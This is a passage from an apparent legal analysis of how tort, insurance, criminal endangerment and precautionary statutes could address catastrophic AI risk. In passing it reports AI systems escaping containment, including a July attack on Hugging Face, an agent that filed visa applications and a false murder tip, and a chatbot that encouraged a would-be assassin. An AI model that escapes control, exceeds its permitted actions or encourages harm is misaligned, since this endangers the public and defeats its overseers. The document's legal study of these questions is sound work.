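However, the commentary on section 520 allows the likelihood of harm to be comparatively small if the possible harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion. This standard is much closer to Justice Ryan's position in *Wilsonville* than to the test for an injunction. Judges can probably accept the lower threshold because they only make the defendant pay for actual harm, so a wrong prediction does not shut down the activity.

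Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on how a judge describes the activity. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and van der Merwe and colleagues think this could help a plaintiff. But much of the public now uses the products. The commentary on the newer Restatement treats power lines as common because they run everywhere, although only the utility operates them. An AI company would make the same argument about its models. The argument works well for an ordinary chatbot but less well for an experimental agent that no customer has used. A plaintiff should therefore define the activity narrowly, as testing or training models that can attack other systems.

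Henson, who teaches law at the University of Missouri, would drop the common usage factor for AI. She points out that the 1977 Restatement makes aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, although flying is common, because people below cannot protect themselves. She also compares AI to early nuclear power, another valuable technology whose makers could not fully predict its effects. She would also remove the location factor and add one for harm that nobody could foresee even with reasonable care.

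Her own test case, which is very different from frontier training, is software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It passed over sicker Black patients because it predicted their costs instead of their needs. She finds that three of the six existing factors favour strict liability. Her new factor also conflicts with the Restatement (Third), which requires a foreseeable risk, although one can foresee serious damage from a model without knowing how it would happen. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) adopt the nuclear comparison in *Catastrophic Liability* but acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear compared with those of a reactor accident.

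Weil argues that the dispute over AI risk is a reason to prefer liability to regulation, because a regulator has to decide how dangerous AI is before writing a rule, while a court can wait and make developers pay for whatever harm occurs. That is true once strict liability applies, but under the common law a judge must first decide that the risk is "highly significant", so the court has to address the same dispute. Weil's argument therefore works better for a statute, in which the legislature has already made that decision.

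Precedent is probably the largest obstacle. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts are quite hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and that they typically refuse to apply the doctrine to a manufacturer after it has sold the dangerous object. Most judges use AI or know people who do, and law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that judges are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they think AI is socially useful.

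A first case based on the 2026 incidents would therefore probably fail. A plaintiff would have a much better chance after an accident that injured people even though the developer had followed every known precaution.

One argument for staying with negligence, made by a contributor to Lawfare, is that strict liability draws attention away from the people who build AI systems, while a negligence trial puts their decisions under scrutiny. The public might learn more about what went wrong from such a trial, but the plaintiff would need expensive experts and access to internal records to win.

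### Recent proposals

Legislators can avoid the common law test by declaring an activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that does this for AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Strict liability would apply only after a catastrophe, which the institute defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A victim could recover the full loss from any developer in the chain. A company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers others need to run and alter it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

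The high threshold protects smaller businesses and makes the bill easier to pass, but the bill therefore adds nothing for the accidents most likely to happen first. The Hugging Face attack almost certainly would not qualify. The bill would help most with disasters that cost at least $1 billion but no more than the developer can pay.

Weil helped design a narrower measure, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The user could not have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. The bill would make the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort had a human committed it, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen that conduct.

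Interest grew after the escapes of 2026. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a federal bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced another that would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Kahn (2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*) warns that strict liability could curtail open source AI and push AI companies into competition with their own customers. The concern about open source is serious because a developer cannot recall published weights or monitor who uses them.

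### Punitive damages for near-misses

None of these measures would make a developer pay for a disaster that costs more than anyone could pay. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

Suppose that deploying a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an uninsurable $10 trillion loss and a 10% chance of a warning accident, a smaller failure of the same kind whose victims can sue.

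- Expected uninsurable loss: 1/10,000 × $10 trillion = $1 billion.
- Punitive award after a warning accident: $1 billion ÷ 10% = $10 billion.

Before deployment, the developer faces a 10% chance of paying $10 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion. It therefore has the same reason to avoid the catastrophe as it would if it could pay for the whole loss. The developer pays this award in addition to compensating the people the accident hurt.

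Jurors would have to estimate both probabilities, probably after hearing experts who disagree. If they put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a million, the award falls to $100 million. Weil replies in the interview that jurors' estimates only need to be right on average, because the developer responds to the average award it expects. But their estimates may be biased. People who have just heard about an accident tend to think it was more predictable than it was, and a local jury may not be neutral about a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

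As Weil acknowledges, current law allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A legislature could change that rule, but not the Supreme Court's constitutional limits on the size of awards. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the warning accident did $50 million of harm, a $10 billion punitive award would be 200 times the compensation.

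In *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), the Court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which would include nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would have killed. The one precedent that helps Weil's argument is *TXO v Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld a $10 million award over an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But that case involved deliberate fraud, and the larger loss would have fallen mainly on the plaintiff. A $10 billion award for a near-miss would probably not survive an appeal.

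*Whether there would be a warning accident.* The rarer such accidents are, the larger the award has to be.

| Chance of a warning accident | Award needed to charge the developer $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion |

Weil puts the limit of current insurance at about $10 billion, so only the first of these awards is clearly collectable from an insurer. Almost no company could pay the last. If an AI system behaved well until it was able to do enormous damage, there would be no award at all. The escapes of 2026 suggest that warnings may be frequent, but most of the known incidents hurt nobody, so courts would have no claim on which to award punitive damages.

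Punitive damages might lead developers to prevent only the small accidents. For example, a $100 million filter might halve the chance of a warning accident but do nothing about the catastrophe. A developer would buy it because its expected punitive damages would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, but the $10 trillion loss would be just as likely. Weil would therefore base the award partly on how far preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk. The award would be small if a superficial fix could have prevented the accident, and large if the accident had the same underlying cause as the catastrophe. This is the right principle, but jurors would need to know which causes the accident and the catastrophe have in common, and AI researchers do not agree about that.

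Developers might also avoid looking for accidents, because a company that could owe $10 billion for what it finds has less reason to search. Kahn reports that Anthropic told the affected governments about an agent's visa applications and false murder tip only months later, apparently because it had just found them in old logs. Weil's scheme would need a duty to keep and report such records.

### Price-Anderson and compulsory insurance

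Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a reactor accident might, at worst, kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover. According to Henson, the industry told Congress it would withdraw unless the law limited its liability. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, added $500 million of federal money to the private cover and capped liability at the total, about 8% of the worst-case estimate of property damage. Congress picked the $500 million arbitrarily, partly to avoid frightening "the country or the Congress to death".

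The act now relies on two layers of private money. On Henson's 2024 figures, the first is about $500 million of insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to $131 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $13 billion. After a serious release of radiation, operators waive most of their defences, so victims need to prove only that the accident caused their loss and how large it was. Congress decides whether to pay for losses above the cap.

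No accident has yet exhausted the first layer. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost $71 million, so the scheme remains untested against a catastrophe. Japan's government has put the cost of the Fukushima accident at over 20 trillion yen, well above $100 billion. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap limits what the industry pays, not the damage an accident can do. German law instead set no cap on what a reactor operator owed, although it required only €2.5 billion of guaranteed funds.

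Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making developers of the most capable AI models strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap well above what it could pay by itself, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that the companies that win a race to build AI are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and that insurance would make them pay a premium based on someone else's estimate of it.

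Insurers can also supervise the people they insure. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect reactors, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that they work hard to price the risk at each site. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. Trout recounts that when one utility didn't heed the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal.

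The cap is the plan's weak point when it comes to the largest risks. Trout suggests that raising it much above $200 billion would reduce developers' activity without making them more careful. But for a risk of human extinction, less activity may be what is needed. In the earlier example, a developer insured up to $200 billion would pay a fair premium of $20 million for the 1-in-10,000 risk, while the expected loss is $1 billion. The insurer would have little reason to care whether an accident cost $200 billion or $10 trillion. Trout leaves losses of that size to a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which proposes the government as insurer of last resort.

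Raising even $200 billion would be hard. If private insurers supplied $10 billion and six developers shared the rest, as reactor operators do, each would owe nearly $32 billion for a competitor's accident. This would give them a strong reason to monitor one another, which is the purpose of a similar proposal in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025). It would also give them a reason to dispute what counts as an accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts such disputes over what qualifies as an "AI incident", which is much less obvious than a release of radiation.

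Weil also wants insurance to be compulsory for training as well as deployment. A developer would then have to satisfy an insurer before starting a training run, even if no earlier accident had given warning. If no insurer would cover the run at a price the developer could afford, the run could not lawfully go ahead. Only a legislature could create such a requirement, and it would have to decide how much cover a training run needs, which again depends on how dangerous the run is.

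## Crimes of endangerment

A developer may keep taking a risk for as long as it can afford the damages or insurance premiums. Criminal law can forbid the risk itself. Most serious crimes need a victim, but a drunk driver commits an offence even if she hits nobody. Legislators usually write such offences for a specific danger, though a few general ones punish anyone who recklessly endangers other people.

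### What a prosecutor must prove

Many American states based their general endangerment offence on section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template. Pennsylvania's *Recklessly endangering another person* closely follows the Code and covers anyone who recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury.

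The offence does not require anyone to be hurt, but the prosecutor must prove recklessness, which the Code defines as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Someone who never noticed the risk was at most negligent, which is not enough for a conviction.

The Code does not quantify "substantial". Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, describes a sliding scale on which a less probable harm must be graver for the risk to be criminal. Benefits also count, and he writes that the dangers of dynamite may be justified to build a hospital but not to entertain an explosives club. In the *Wilsonville* landfill case, Justice Ryan favored a similar scale for injunctions.

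Sentences for endangerment are light. Robinson points out that reckless conduct is manslaughter, a serious felony, if it kills someone, but only a misdemeanor if everybody survives. In Pennsylvania the maximum is two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The Code has a separate offence of risking a catastrophe, for people who recklessly use explosives, poison gas, radioactive material or other means of causing widespread harm. Pennsylvania punishes this offence with up to seven years in prison.

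Canada and England have criminal versions of public nuisance. Canada's is common nuisance, under the *Criminal Code* (Government of Canada, 2019). In England, section 78 of the *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022* replaced the common law offence with a statutory one.

| Offence | What the defendant must have done | Harm that counts | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 211.2 | Recklessly endangered another person | Death or serious injury | 1 year |
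| Canada, section 180 | Acted unlawfully or breached a legal duty, and so endangered the public or injured somebody | Harm to life, safety or health | 2 years |
| England and Wales, section 78 | Intentionally or recklessly created a risk to the public or a section of it, without a reasonable excuse | Death, injury, disease, property damage, or serious distress or inconvenience | 10 years |

The first people convicted under section 78 were climate protesters who climbed onto the Silverstone track during the 2022 British Grand Prix. The cars had already slowed because of an unrelated crash, and none hit anyone on the track. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in *Joshua Smith & Ors v R* (2024) and told juries to consider the risk the defendants created, not whether harm followed. The risk must be "real, not fanciful" and fall on a group rather than one person, though the court set no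 minimum number. Prosecutors brought at least 201 charges against protesters in the offence's first six months, according to a press report cited in Doughty Street Chambers' *The use of the new statutory public nuisance offence*.

These offences leave a large gap. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered, has no general crime of reckless endangerment, although public nuisance is a misdemeanor there. Federal law has no general endangerment crime either. The English offence might apply to Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

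### From stray bullets to AI

Firing a gun into the air over a town is a straightforward example of endangerment. Suppose the bullet comes down at random on a square kilometre where 5,000 people are outdoors, each taking up 0.2 square metres when seen from above. Together they cover 1,000 of the million square metres, so about one shot in a thousand hits somebody. That risk can be enough for a conviction, because the shooter knows about the danger and has no good reason to create it.

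Hawaii prosecutors do not need the calculation when someone intentionally fires a gun in a populated area, because the state separately forbids doing so, as WomensLaw's *707-714 Reckless endangering in the second degree* shows. The Hawaii State Legislature notes a 2004 ruling that upheld a conviction based on testimony from a vendor and a dirt biker.

If a contractor builds a bridge with substandard steel, engineers can measure the danger by testing the steel and calculating the load at which it will fail. If he knew the steel was weak and used it to save money, he was reckless. If his supplier deceived him, he may have been careless at most. If the designer allowed a large enough safety margin that even weak steel would hold, there may have been no danger to punish.

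Pennsylvania's supreme court considered a similar danger in *Commonwealth v Karetny* (2005). Two men had allegedly kept a nightclub open on a Philadelphia pier after learning that the pier was failing. The pier collapsed and killed three women. The court let prosecutors pursue a charge of risking a catastrophe alongside the charges for the deaths.

When a laboratory handles a dangerous pathogen carelessly, the research may be valuable enough to justify some risk, so a prosecutor would base the case on the carelessness. The closest decided case is probably *R v Thornton* (1993), in which a man gave blood to the Canadian Red Cross knowing that it contained HIV antibodies. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld his conviction for common nuisance in four sentences, which the HIV Justice Network's *Canada* (1993) reproduces. The Red Cross's screening had caught the infected blood, but the Ontario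 Court of Appeal had already held that even a slight risk endangers the public when the potential harm is catastrophic, which is very close to Justice Ryan's view.

Thornton breached a legal duty to take reasonable care, which applies to anyone who does a lawful act that may endanger life. The duty would plausibly apply to a laboratory, and perhaps to an AI developer working in Canada.

Finally, suppose a developer trains an AI system that it says might escape its control. The prosecutor can prove awareness of the risk by quoting the developer, evidence that most prosecutors of careless laboratories would lack. The danger is much harder to prove. Smallpox is known to kill, but a partly trained model may turn out to be harmless, and even a capable one endangers nobody until it can affect something outside the data centre.

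The July attack on Hugging Face shows that models can escape containment. But the attack threatened a company's systems, and no one has shown that it threatened a person's life, so it would probably not count as endangerment under the Model Penal Code. English law also covers property damage and serious inconvenience, so a prosecutor there would have a better chance if the people at risk amounted to a section of the public.

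### Whether building dangerous AI is already a crime

*Is it a federal crime in the US to develop AGI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a hypothetical company that secretly builds artificial general intelligence. Its staff know the system may cause human extinction but mean no harm. One commenter suggests this should count as reckless endangerment, and asks how much experts would have to agree before a court treated the work as dangerous.

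The argument for prosecution under a state law like Pennsylvania's is that the developer knowingly endangers people who never agreed to the risk, in order to make money or beat its competitors. A gunman can be guilty of a crime for taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a single stranger. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so it could also count as substantial on Robinson's sliding scale. People who favour prosecution compare AI companies to builders who do shoddy work on a safety-critical structure, or to the owner of a dangerous animal who fails to restrain it.

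An endangerment charge also doesn't require proof that the trigger of a disaster was foreseeable, a requirement that has defeated prosecutors after real disasters. In 1976, a New York chewing gum factory exploded, killing six workers, months after an insurer had warned the company about explosive dust. In *People v Warner-Lambert* (1980), the state's highest court dismissed the homicide charges because the prosecutors had not shown that anyone could have foreseen what set off the explosion. For endangerment, they would have needed to prove only that the dust put the workers in danger and that the managers knew it.

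But the danger has to be concrete. Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20* requires conduct that "creates a substantial risk". Pennsylvania's statute is looser and covers conduct that "may place" someone in danger, but the state's judges read it strictly. In *Commonwealth v Trowbridge* (1978), they held that pointing an unloaded gun at people is not reckless endangerment, because it frightens them without putting them in danger. The same reasoning applies to a model that cannot do what its developer fears.

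The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Williams* (2003) shows how this can defeat a prosecution even when the defendant behaved appallingly. Williams learned that he had HIV, hid it from his girlfriend and went on having unprotected sex with her for a year. The judges called his recklessness "shocking", but they would not convict him of aggravated assault, since he had possibly infected her before he knew. If so, his later conduct did not endanger her. (He was still guilty of an attempt and of common nuisance.)

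A jury in an AI case would have to find only that there was a substantial risk of disaster, not that disaster was likely. But it would have to be sure of that risk beyond reasonable doubt, and credible experts would testify that the risk was negligible. In the bullet, bridge and blood cases, by contrast, nobody seriously disputes how the harm would happen.

The word "unjustifiable" is a bigger obstacle for prosecutors, because it lets the defence argue that the benefits justify the risk. A developer would call doctors to describe the drugs that AI has helped to find, and would argue that if it stopped, less careful rivals would develop the technology first. The jurors, many of whom would use AI products, would in effect be deciding whether the industry is worth its risks. Robinson's own draft code would exempt risky conduct that is common and that the public generally thinks lawful.

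A prosecutor could avoid most of this by charging narrower conduct, such as running one test of a dangerous model without anyone monitoring it. Skipping the monitoring saves only time and money. But the jury would then consider the danger from that one test, which may be small, and the argument about extinction would play little part in the case.

Robinson also objects that people cannot learn from the Code in advance which risks are criminal, because it leaves jurors to decide afterwards whether the defendant was blameworthy. Most people can guess that firing over a town is illegal, but a developer that openly trains models and has governments among its customers could fairly say it had no warning that training them was a crime.

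A guilty mind can also be hard to find inside a company. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a "many hands" problem, in which a bad outcome has so many contributors that no individual is clearly responsible. In the July attack, one engineer might have seen an alert, another might have understood it, and a third might have had the authority to stop the test. All three may have been careless without consciously disregarding the risk. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is usually guilty of an offence like this only if its board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the conduct.

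This objection is weaker when applied to the decision to train a frontier model at all, because top executives make that decision and several have published their own estimates of the risk.

Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers, covering public harm and systemic risks, so that prosecutors would not have to prove intent. England already has something similar for employers in general. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires them to protect the public from risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the museum had poorly maintained cooling towers where the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease could grow. The Court of Appeal held that the prosecutor did not have to prove that any bacteria had reached the public, because the possibility of danger was enough. A court can fine the employer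 without limit. A charge under the Act seems more promising against a company than reckless endangerment, though nobody knows whether a judge would extend it to an AI model that might escape.

In California, an endangerment crime might be more useful in a civil court than in a criminal one. The state's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices. In *Stop Youth Addiction v Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff use it against shops that allegedly broke a criminal law by selling cigarettes to children, without requiring that the shops be convicted first. A plaintiff could likewise argue that an AI test amounts to criminal public nuisance and ask for an injunction, but would have to prove the nuisance to the civil standard.

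### Florida's criminal investigation

Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, but it concerns a crime that has already happened. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'* reports that he accuses the company of facilitating the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The accused gunman had allegedly used ChatGPT. WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026) says the June lawsuit followed a probe that had expanded to cover possible criminal charges. The lawsuit, in which Uthmeier has raised the danger from future models, is a civil case.

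The shooting case doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability, but it is difficult because an accomplice normally has to intend to help with the crime. Krook discusses the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle, and the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But a chatbot cannot form a criminal intent in law, and the judge did not focus on whether Replika was liable.

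In September, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* lists heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring of the company. A monitor could help prevent later harm, but the state could appoint one only after a chatbot had contributed to a crime.

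## Statutes that let officials act on risk

A prosecutor who charges endangerment must prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt. Legislators can set a lower standard by passing a precautionary statute, which lets officials restrict an activity on evidence of risk, without proof of harm. American statutes of this kind follow three designs, which differ most in which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

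| Design | Example | What sets it in motion | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power | Laws on toxic chemicals and hazardous waste | An official sues or issues an order over one hazard | Usually the official |
| Endangerment standard | Clean Air Act | An official finds that a pollutant endangers health, then limits it across an industry | It depends how much doubt the statute allows |
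| Licensing | Laws on new drugs and nuclear reactors | A company applies for permission | The company |

### Emergency powers

Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets the head of the Environmental Protection Agency ask a federal court to seize a chemical, or to make its manufacturer recall it, buy it back or warn the public. The chemical must present "an imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury". Since 2016 officials have had to judge that risk without considering costs.

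Under the Act, a risk is "imminent" if it is likely to cause injury before EPA could finish an ordinary rule to prevent it. If a rule would take three years, for example, the injury must be likely within those three years. This is a sensible test for when officials may skip the normal procedure, but the word "likely" may exclude a small chance of an enormous disaster, as it does in *Winter*.

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) allows legal action over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Section 7003 lets EPA sue or issue its own order. It originally covered only waste that "is presenting" such a danger, but Congress changed the wording to "may present" in 1980. Section 7002 lets "any person" sue, usually after 90 days' notice, unless the government is already dealing with the problem. Private citizens cannot use section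 7002 to stop a new hazardous waste site from opening, but local governments can.

Judges have read "may present" broadly. The threat has to exist now, but the injury can be years away and may never happen. Fletcher, the English paper maker who lost his suit because the waste heap upstream might not leak for years, would have had a good case under RCRA.

*Maine People's Alliance v Mallinckrodt* (2006) concerned a chemical plant that had put mercury into the Penobscot River. The company argued that its opponents had to show serious harm was probable. A federal appeals court required only a "reasonable prospect" of serious harm from a near-term threat, and upheld an order that made the company pay for a scientific study of the river. The remedy was modest, but the study eventually led to a cleanup settlement of at least $187 million.

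Some claims still fail this standard. In *Simsbury-Avon Preservation Club v Metacon Gun Club* (2009), another appeals court rejected a claim about lead at a shooting range. The plaintiffs had shown that lead in the soil exceeded state guidelines, but not that anyone was likely enough to be exposed to it.

EPA's *Comparison of RCRA § 7003 to Other Enforcement and Response Authorities* (1997) lists several similar powers in other environmental laws. These powers all concern physical hazards, and an AI model is neither a chemical nor waste, so officials would need a new statute to have such a power over AI.

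### How uncertain a danger may be

Reserve Mining processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and dumped about 67,000 tons of crushed rock into Lake Superior every day. In 1973 the federal government and other plaintiffs argued that the rock contained fibres similar to asbestos. Duluth and other towns drew drinking water from the lake. Workers who breathed asbestos had high rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking it was dangerous.

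The trial lasted 139 days and included more than 100 witnesses. Court-appointed experts examined tissue from people who had recently died in Duluth and found it virtually free of the fibres. The judge nevertheless ordered the plant, which employed about 3,000 people, to stop its discharges immediately.

In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the Eighth Circuit kept the injunction but changed its terms. The court held that no harm to public health had yet been shown and that the danger was not imminent. But the federal water pollution law covered discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons", which the court read to include potential harm, so "an acceptable but unproved medical theory" that the fibres might cause cancer was enough. Because the risk was uncertain, the court gave the company a reasonable time to move its waste onto land or close the plant. The company had to start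 reducing its air pollution immediately because the evidence that it was dangerous was stronger.

The court was less flexible about punishment. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976) describes a later appeal in which the judges upheld fines because the waste had discoloured the water, but refused to treat "reasonable medical concern" as proof of the "material adverse effects" that the company's permit forbade. They also upheld a July 1977 deadline for ending the discharges, but the courts later extended it, and Reserve kept dumping until 1980. Later studies found no clear rise in cancer from Duluth's water.

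By the early 1970s, cars running on leaded petrol produced about 90% of the lead in American air. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous in large doses, but scientists could not isolate the effect of exhaust fumes because people also absorb lead from food and old paint. The Clean Air Act let EPA restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA found "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and in 1973 ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years. The makers of lead additives sued, arguing that EPA needed proof of actual or at least probable harm.

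The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge Wright, who later decided the frost bacteria case, reasoned that a danger need not end in harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. He thought another section of the same Act did require actual harm, because under it a pollutant had to have an "adverse effect". He also rejected any fixed probability threshold, writing that health can be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or from a greater risk of a lesser harm. Because deciding how much risk is too much is partly a question of policy, EPA had to give adequate reasons but did not have to prove every step as a fact.

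Wright took from *Reserve Mining* the principle that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Justice Ryan wanted the same sliding scale for injunctions. Taken literally, the principle would let officials act against a technology that had only a minute chance of killing everyone. Wright did not have to go that far, because EPA had found a significant risk and nobody disputed that lead is toxic.

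EPA turned out to be right about lead. The average blood lead level in Americans fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in gasoline. Congress endorsed Wright's approach in 1977 by rewriting several parts of the Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

A regulator could not rely on *Ethyl* as much today. Wright gave "great deference" to EPA's reading of the statute, but since *Loper Bright v Raimondo* (2024) judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They still tend to respect an agency's judgement about scientific evidence.

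### The Benzene decision

Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court was much more demanding. Benzene, a common industrial chemical, causes leukaemia in workers who breathe enough of it. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence of leukaemia at far higher levels but very little at 10. OSHA reasoned that the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly achieve, since nobody knew of a safe level for a chemical that causes cancer.

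In *Industrial Union Department v American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision, the Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit probably left workers facing a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant and take steps to reduce it.

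Officials therefore have to show that there is probably a significant risk, which is much easier than showing that harm is probable. The risk can be as low as one in a thousand. Stevens also let agencies use cautious assumptions supported by reputable scientific thought, and he did not require a precise figure. But if experts disagree about whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, the agency has to persuade a court that the higher figure is more likely to be right.

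Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, thought this would stop regulators from protecting workers whenever the science was incomplete. Later events gave his view some support. OSHA estimated that working at 10 parts per million for a career would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, almost a hundred times Stevens's example, and adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987. The finding made the rule easier to defend, but workers had lost nine years of protection.

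*Ethyl* and the Benzene decision interpreted different statutes, so neither overrules the other. A legislature that wants officials to act on a small chance of a very large harm would be wise to say so in the statute, because a court might otherwise require them to show a significant risk, however large the potential harm.

### The greenhouse-gas finding

The most important endangerment finding in American law, which is no longer in force, concerned greenhouse gases. In December 2009, after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Massachusetts v EPA*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that six of these gases together form air pollution that endangers public health and welfare. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA to Revisit Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2025), EPA affirmed the finding in 2016 and relied on it to limit emissions from cars, power plants and other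 sources.

EPA announced on 12 February 2026 that it was rescinding the finding and repealing all its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the agency argued that it has no authority over pollutants without immediate and direct local or regional effects, that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. When it first proposed the repeal in 2025, EPA had also argued that climate science was too uncertain, drawing on a report by five outside scientists. A federal judge later ruled that the Energy Department's use of those scientists had broken the law requiring advisory committees to be open and balanced.

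The repeal took effect on 20 April (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*, 2026). States, health groups and some businesses have challenged it in the D.C. Circuit. E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* reported that environmental groups asked to wait 90 days before the parties proposed a briefing schedule, to give EPA time to reconsider. The case was still pending on 19 November 2026 (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026).

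EPA's second reason resembles an argument that the lead industry lost in *Ethyl*. The manufacturers said that EPA had to consider lead from petrol by itself, and Wright answered that the relevant measure was the total lead in a child's blood. Officials could not regulate a danger with many small sources if they had to ignore every source too small to do the damage alone. EPA can reply that the atmosphere mixes emissions from the whole world, so cutting one country's vehicle emissions achieves far less than taking lead out of its petrol did.

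The first reason matters most for the future, because if the court agrees that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, a later administration could not restore the finding without a new law. The Harvard programme notes that this could also allow nuisance suits against polluters. The Supreme Court blocked such suits under federal common law in *American Electric Power v Connecticut* (2011) because Congress had given EPA the job of regulating greenhouse gas emissions.

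The repeal also exposes a weakness of this design. Only officials can make an endangerment finding, and they may later withdraw it.

### Licensing

Licensing requires the company to produce evidence of safety. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse to approve a new drug if the manufacturer's tests "do not show that such drug is safe", so the FDA does not have to show that the drug is dangerous.

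In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had no evidence that it harmed unborn children, but she thought the safety data were poor and kept sending the application back. An official with only an emergency power would have had no evidence to take to court. By the time doctors traced severe birth defects to the drug, it had injured about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them in the United States.

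Congress also requires a licence for nuclear reactors, and regulators must find that a plant will give "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Courts have read this standard to allow some risk. In *Power Reactor Development Co v International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), unions challenged a permit to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers had said they lacked the information to be sure it would be safe there. The Supreme Court upheld the permit because the company would have to prove the reactor safe before running it.

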